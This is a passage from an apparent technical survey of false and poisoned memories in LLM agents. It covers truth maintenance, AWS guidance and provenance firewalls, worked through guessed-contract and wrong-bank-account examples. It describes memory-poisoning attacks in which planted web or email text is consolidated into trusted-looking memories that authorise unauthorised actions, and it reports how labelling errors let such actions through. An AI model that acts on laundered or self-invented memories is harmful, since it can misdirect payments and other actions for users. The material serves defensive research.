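Jon Doyle worked out this idea in the 1970s. In *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, Doyle (1977) had a program record the justifications for its beliefs, so that it could trace each belief to its underlying assumptions and update its beliefs when it withdrew an assumption. He developed the method in his Massachusetts Institute of Technology master's thesis, which McAllester (1990) dates to 1978 in *Truth Maintenance*, and in a 1979 journal article.

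In a simple version, the program holds some premises without further justification. It holds any other belief only if it also holds every part of at least one justification for that belief. For Harlow, the record might look like this.

| Belief | Rests on |
|---|---|
| The contract began on 9 November last year | Database reading |
| The term is 12 months | Assumption |
| The contract renews on 9 November this year | The start date and the 12-month term |
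| The renewal call should be on 26 October | The renewal date |
| The other client's review must move | The date of the call |

If the manager withdraws the 12-month assumption, the renewal date loses its only justification, and the call and the change to the other client's review then lose theirs. The start date stays because it never depended on the assumption. If the agent had also read 9 November in a signed contract, the renewal date would have a second justification and would stay too.

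The method can also work backwards from a contradiction. If a new document shows that the contract runs until next year, the program traces the conflicting renewal date to the assumptions behind it and finds the 12-month term. Doyle called this dependency-directed backtracking.

A belief's chain of reasons must also lead back to the premises without passing through the belief itself. The agent's later note about the booked call rests on the renewal date, so the note can't count as a reason to believe that date. The same rule would have stopped the answers in Chen and colleagues' stores from counting as new evidence for the records they came from.

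Doyle (1983) later preferred the term "reason maintenance", calling it "a less deceptive name". The program checks that its beliefs still have reasons. It cannot detect a false premise until someone withdraws it or a contradiction appears.

### Why language models make this harder

A classical problem solver reported each inference as it made it. A language model may read 20 records and write a plan without showing which of them mattered. Software can log what was in the model's context, but Wang and colleagues point out that this overstates what the model relied on. To find out whether a result depended on a record, someone has to remove or change the record, repeat the step, and see whether the result changes. Asking the model isn't enough, because it can cite a record it didn't use or leave out one it did.

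An easier approach is to treat every record in view as a dependency. Suppose the agent has 20 records in view whenever it writes a note and relies on two of them. If someone withdraws a record, the software would flag every note written with that record in view, but on average only one in ten would have relied on it. Reviewing the rest would be wasted work, but that may be acceptable if withdrawals are rare.

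Merging records causes a different problem because it can obscure which source supports each fact. Suppose a nightly job combines several records into "Harlow Dental renews on 9 November, and M. Osei handles the paperwork." If the job keeps no pointers, the new sentence has no link to the 12-month assumption, so withdrawing the assumption leaves the sentence in place. When TierMem merges an old summary with a new finding, the result keeps the pointers from both. The software could then find the merged record, but it couldn't tell which half to remove, because the pointers belong to the whole sentence. After many merges, a record might point to 50 pages, and withdrawing a claim from any of them would put the whole record in doubt.

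A model may also add a connection that none of the originals contained, for example that Osei handles the paperwork because the renewal is close. The combined sentence would have several sources, but none would support that connection. Keeping each claim as a separate record with pointers to its own sources avoids most of this. The agent can still combine the claims into readable prose when it needs them, as long as it doesn't save the prose as a new fact.

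Wang and colleagues found no measurement of how well agents make such repairs. None of the 25 benchmarks in their catalogue scores whether a system can use its records to undo an error. Only two, including LoCoMo, focus on memory, and neither tests whether a system can trace a memory to its source.

### Amazon's advice to builders

*AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, part of the guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for people who build agents, recommends checking a model's output against reference text before it enters memory, with stricter thresholds where safety is at stake. For important outputs, AWS recommends that a second model compare the result with the original context. It advises against relying on the first model's own account of its uncertainty, since that model may sound confident about things it invented. The confidence score stored with a memory should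 come from these separate checks.

If a check finds a hallucination, AWS recommends flagging everything the agent wrote to memory in that session and warning other agents that may have read it. Those agents should not use the flagged entries until they have been rechecked. This method requires a record of which session each entry came from, but not of how entries depend on each other. It suits errors that are found quickly. The Harlow guess spread through a nightly job and a planning session a week later, so flagging one session's entries would miss some of the affected records unless the warning also covered the later ones.

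Amazon's own memory product, AgentCore Memory, includes part of this design. When new information arrives, a language model compares it with similar stored memories and decides whether to add it, update a memory or skip it. The product marks outdated memories as invalid instead of deleting them, so a developer can trace how a false claim entered the store. Like the session records in Anthropic's memory for managed agents, this history can show where a claim came from but not whether it is true.

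AWS does not report how much any of these steps reduces false memories. The closest measurements are for Zhang and Li's admission gate, which checks facts before storage. It worked well on short texts but admitted many false facts from longer conversations. A developer who follows the guidance would therefore need to test the check on the agent's real notes, using the original tool results as the reference text.

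## A limit on what an unconfirmed memory can authorise

Some false memories will get past any check made when they are stored, so a designer may also want to limit the harm they can do later. One way is to let the agent read a doubtful memory but stop it from making a payment or deleting a file because of it. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, propose such a system, the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall. They designed it against attackers who plant text for an agent to find and store, but its rules depend on where a memory came from, so they can also limit the harm from an agent's own mistakes.

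### Authority that rewriting cannot raise

Under the firewall's principle, rewriting a memory may preserve its information but must not raise its authority, meaning the kinds of action it can justify. Suppose a web page states that a client prefers a certain courier, and a nightly job shortens this to "User prefers this courier". The shortened version reads like the user's own preference, but the firewall still treats it as a statement from a web page.

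Each memory is a record with six fields:

*m* = (*c*, *s*, *τ*, *h*, *r*, *e*)

The content *c* is the text itself. The other fields hold its source *s*, its trust level *τ*, the history *h* of how software has transformed it, its risk labels *r*, and a flag *e* for memories that derive from outside observations. The principle then becomes a minimum rule:

auth(*q*) ≤ min { auth(*o*) : *o* supports *q* }

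Here *q* is a claim that bears on an action, such as an account number, and each *o* is an observation that supports it. A claim has no more authority than its least trusted source. The only exception is when the platform has recorded an event, such as a confirmation by the user, that matches the same user, target, class of action and scope. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a similar protection layer, traces the rule to a 1977 report by Kenneth Biba on computer security.

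Xu and colleagues sort tool calls into five classes and set a minimum trust level for each. The classes are READ (searching and retrieving), NAV (steps such as opening a saved workflow), EFFECT (posting, sending email and deleting files), PURCHASE (payments and bookings) and CREDENTIAL (password changes). The table lists the trust levels from lowest to highest, with the actions each can support.

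| Trust level | Where the memory came from | Actions it can support |
|---|---|---|
| UNKNOWN | No recorded source | None |
| EXTERNAL | Web pages, emails, documents | READ |
| TRUSTEDTOOL | An authenticated tool | READ |
| USERHISTORY | The user's past instructions and preferences | READ, NAV |
| USER_CONFIRMED | A recorded confirmation by the user | All five classes |
| SYSTEM | The platform itself | All five classes |

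A memory from a trusted tool can therefore authorise no more than a memory from a web page. Even an account number that the agent copied correctly from its own company's database needs confirmation before a payment.

### Labels that the model cannot write

The platform (the software around the model) fills in every field except the text. It takes the source from the channel on which the information arrived, the confirmation from an event in the user interface, and the risk class from the tool's specification. If the model writes "confirmed by the user" in a note, the note gains no authority, because the gate that checks each tool call reads only the platform's fields. Likewise, naming Anthropic's security staff would have given Claudius's invented note no extra authority. *Manufactured Confidence* found that agents responded to how confident a record sounded and mostly ignored the source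 it named, which is another reason to enforce the limit outside the text.

The platform still has to identify the channel correctly. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that two deployed coding agents insert model-written summaries as user messages, so a label based on a message's position could attribute the model's words to the user.

Before a tool call runs, the gate must also identify which memories supplied the call's details. It uses explicit pointers if the call has them, and otherwise looks for memories that contain the same account, file or address. If several match, the least trusted one sets the limit. If the match is unclear, the gate counts every retrieved memory as support and again applies the lowest trust level. A confirmed record about one account therefore can't authorise a call involving a different account.

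### A guessed bank account

Suppose the software company that serves Harlow Dental buys its printing from a firm called Calder Print. The agent has to prepare the firm's payment details, but the bank field in the supplier database is empty. The database has an account for Calder Signs, which has the same address. Calder Signs is a separate company, but the model treats the two as one business and saves the note "Calder Print: pay to account 20417733." Three weeks later the manager asks the agent to pay Calder Print's invoice. The agent retrieves the note and prepares a transfer to Calder Signs.

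*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes a similar error, in which an agent chooses the right money-transfer tool but gives it the wrong details. Agents may also make up the details. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use business software, calls this "parameter hallucination".

Xu and colleagues have no trust level for an agent's own conclusions and do not discuss such a case, but their rules imply how it would be handled. The model wrote the Calder note itself, so the note did not arrive through any channel. If the platform leaves its source blank, the rule for missing labels makes it UNKNOWN. A transfer needs USER_CONFIRMED, so the gate blocks it and the agent has to ask the manager to confirm the account. The manager requested the payment but named only the firm, so the account number still comes only from the note.

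The platform might instead trace the number to the Calder Signs entry and label the note TRUSTEDTOOL. That label would be too high, because the database supports the number but not the assumption that the two firms share it. The gate would still block the transfer, since TRUSTEDTOOL is also below USER_CONFIRMED.

Labelling the note UNKNOWN would stop the payment, but UNKNOWN is a poor label for a guess because it also covers records that lost their labels through a software fault. Someone might be able to restore those labels from a log. READ also requires at least EXTERNAL, so a strict gate would not let the agent use the note even to look up whose account it was.

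A separate level for the agent's conclusions, with permission to support READ, would allow that search and still block the transfer. The platform could also tell the manager that the assistant had assumed the two firms share an account. Seeing that assumption might remind the manager that they are different companies, whereas an eight-digit number alone would give little reason to object. Under the minimum rule, anything the agent later derived from the note could rank no higher than the note.

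Other designs differ in how far they trust an agent's conclusions. In *MemLineage* (2026), an entry that a model derives from sufficiently trusted records also counts as trusted, so the Calder note might be trusted as much as the database entry. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, gives the agent's notes their own origin, which lets them inform the agent but not authorise actions. However, the procedure for checking an action, as published, refuses a value only if it came from untrusted outside content, so it would allow a payment to an account number that the model had made up. That is understandable in a defence against attackers, but a separate level for the agent's notes helps only if the gate checks for it.

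Hu and colleagues avoid this gap by treating the model as a source with the lowest authority, so nothing it writes can supply a payee unless the owner approves. They have not yet built the system. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar result by comparing exact values. A payee that the agent writes goes through without a check only if it matches something the user typed or has already confirmed for that tool.

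### Unauthorised actions and blocked ones

Xu and colleagues first tested whether consolidation makes outside content look more authoritative. They had six open models write memories in scenarios based on AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, travel, messaging and office tools. The prompt asked for helpful memories but did not tell the models to track sources. Depending on the model, 95.8% to 100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation.

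The agent carried out the unauthorised action in only 5% to 49% of these cases. With memories from the model that produced the 49%, it also completed only one of 24 legitimate actions when there was no defence, so the low figures may partly reflect how often it failed to act at all. With the firewall it completed all 24. A gate can only refuse actions, so that improvement probably comes from the different way the firewall writes memories.

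A larger test used 726 cases from recorded AgentDojo runs, of which 629 involved an unauthorised action and 97 a legitimate one. Each case also had 20 distracting memories. The table gives the results when the agent retrieved 20 memories at a time.

| Check before acting | Unauthorised actions that passed (%) | Legitimate actions blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| Filter for risky words | 51.8 | 22.7 |
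| Source inferred from the text, strict | 0 | 100 |
| Source inferred from the text, lenient | 98.4 | 2.1 |
| Firewall | 0 | 1.0 |

The checks based only on the text either missed most of the unauthorised actions or blocked many legitimate ones. Another filter looked for phrases typical of planted instructions. It made no difference to the results in the smaller tests, because consolidation had already removed those phrases.

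The firewall's perfect record is partly a result of how the tests were designed. Every unauthorised action was high-risk and had no recorded confirmation, and the firewall refuses all such actions by rule. Every legitimate action had a confirmation. The firewall was therefore unlikely to make a mistake when the labels were intact, so the result mainly shows that the software follows its rules. It provides little evidence of how often a real platform would produce correct labels.

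In the ablations, filtering for signs of a source after ordinary consolidation had no effect in any of four settings, because consolidation had already removed the source. Writing the source into the memory's text without adding a gate didn't help either. In the three settings where a model wrote the memories, the agent carried out unauthorised actions in 97%, 100% and 22% of cases when the text included the source, compared with 87%, 100% and 8% for ordinary memories. A gate without reliable labels stopped every unauthorised action, but in three of the four settings it also stopped every legitimate one.

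One ablation weakens the case for the full design. A simpler filter that used the preserved source information matched the firewall in all four settings, allowing no unauthorised actions and blocking no legitimate ones. Xu and colleagues maintain that the filter can't replace a gate that takes risk into account, but these settings don't show a difference between the two. A test with more low-risk actions might, since a risk-based gate is supposed to let those through.

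### Missing labels and wrong ones

When the researchers removed source labels from 10% of the records, the firewall blocked 11.3% of legitimate actions. It blocked 18.6% when 20% of the labels were missing, and 21.6% when 20% of confirmations were missing. No unauthorised action passed in any of these tests. In the test with distractors, the firewall blocked 20.6% of legitimate actions when the agent retrieved ten memories instead of 20, because the confirmation often wasn't among them.

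Wrong labels are more dangerous than missing ones. Falsely marking 10% of records as confirmed let through 8.8% of unauthorised actions, and relabelling 10% of high-risk actions as read-only let through 11.2%. Mislabelling 10% of outside sources as user history let none through, because user history isn't enough to authorise a high-risk action either. Xu and colleagues treat these errors as tampering, which their guarantee does not cover, but an ordinary bug could have the same effect. If a developer registered the payment tool as read-only, the Calder note could authorise a transfer with any label above UNKNOWN.

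In 50 cases where a high-risk action was blocked for lack of adequate support, one confirmation was enough for it to go ahead. Another 200 cases of low-risk memory use or actions the user had already confirmed needed no extra confirmation. The researchers did not study how people respond to many such requests over months. Even a correct number from the supplier database needs confirmation, so the manager might stop reading the requests. Kwon's instruction to distrust every record carries the same risk.

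### Source as a preference in search

Some memory systems use provenance only to rank search results, so that memories from trusted sources are more likely to reach the agent. Karunanidhi (*Utility Under Attack*, 2026) found that this had no measurable effect at one product's default setting, and that giving provenance more weight could shut out genuine evidence. Ranking also doesn't limit what a false memory can authorise once it reaches the agent. If the Calder note is the only record with an account number for the firm, it may come first even if its source has a low rank.

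*SAFE-Mem* (2026) checks what each claim may be used for before it ranks the results. For example, a sentence from an outside document can serve as a description but cannot give the agent permission to act. This keeps outside information available without letting a close match to the question make up for a weak source.

### False reasons and mistaken approvals

The firewall restricts only actions, so a false memory can still influence what the agent thinks and writes. If the manager asks for a list of suppliers and their accounts, the agent can include the wrong number for Calder Print. The manager might then make the transfer on the bank's website, which the firewall doesn't control. In the Harlow example, the firewall might require confirmation before the agent emailed an invitation to the renewal call, but the wrong date could still affect the monthly plan and the price proposal. Louck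 reports that biased answers remained common under every defence tested, including Louck's own, which deliberately doesn't block them. Several low-risk steps can also combine to cause serious harm, and Xu and colleagues did not fully test such sequences.

Even a high-risk action can have correct details and a false reason. Suppose the manager has confirmed the right account for Calder Print, but the agent has a false note that the January invoice is unpaid, so it tries to pay the invoice again. The account is correct and the amount matches the invoice, so a gate that checks only those details would let the payment through if the earlier confirmation covered it. Hu and colleagues accept this limit in their design, because controlling the decision to act would require software that can interpret how the model reasons about everything in its context.

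Confirmation can fail because the user may share the agent's mistake. A manager who also believes that the two Calder firms are one business will approve the account. The system will then raise the guess from the lowest trust level to USER_CONFIRMED and treat it as better supported than an accurate reading from the supplier database. Jiang and colleagues write of their own system, "Trust denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness."

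The damage from a mistaken approval depends on what the approval covers. In PerMIT, an approval covers an exact value for a particular tool, and the agent can reuse it with no limit on time, purpose or the other details of the call. If the manager had once correctly approved the account for a payment to Calder Signs, the agent could later use that account for Calder Print's invoice without asking again. In Louck's design, each approval covers one payment of a stated amount to a stated payee, so a mistake costs at most that payment, but the manager would have to approve more often.

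Louck also allows a value from an untrusted source to authorise an action if two independent trusted sources support it, such as an internal registry and a confirmation from the bank. Kwon's experiment with an identity directory supports the general idea of checking a second source. For Calder Print, the bank could expose the mistake even if the agent had already copied its guess into the registry. The two sources must be independent, though, so a registry and a report generated from it would count as one.

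That requirement is harder to meet when other agents do the confirming. PerMIT can use a language model in place of the user, and it lets approvals accumulate across a community. In one experiment, an entry needed ten approvals before other agents could use it without checking it themselves. In each run, the agents that wrote and reviewed the entries came from a single model family. In simulations, Jiang and colleagues found that shared errors among reviewers make a bad entry more likely to be accepted, and Asadolahi and colleagues found that models from one family often agreed on wrong grades. If ten agents built on the same model all assume that Calder Print and Calder Signs share an account, their ten approvals may be little better as evidence than one.
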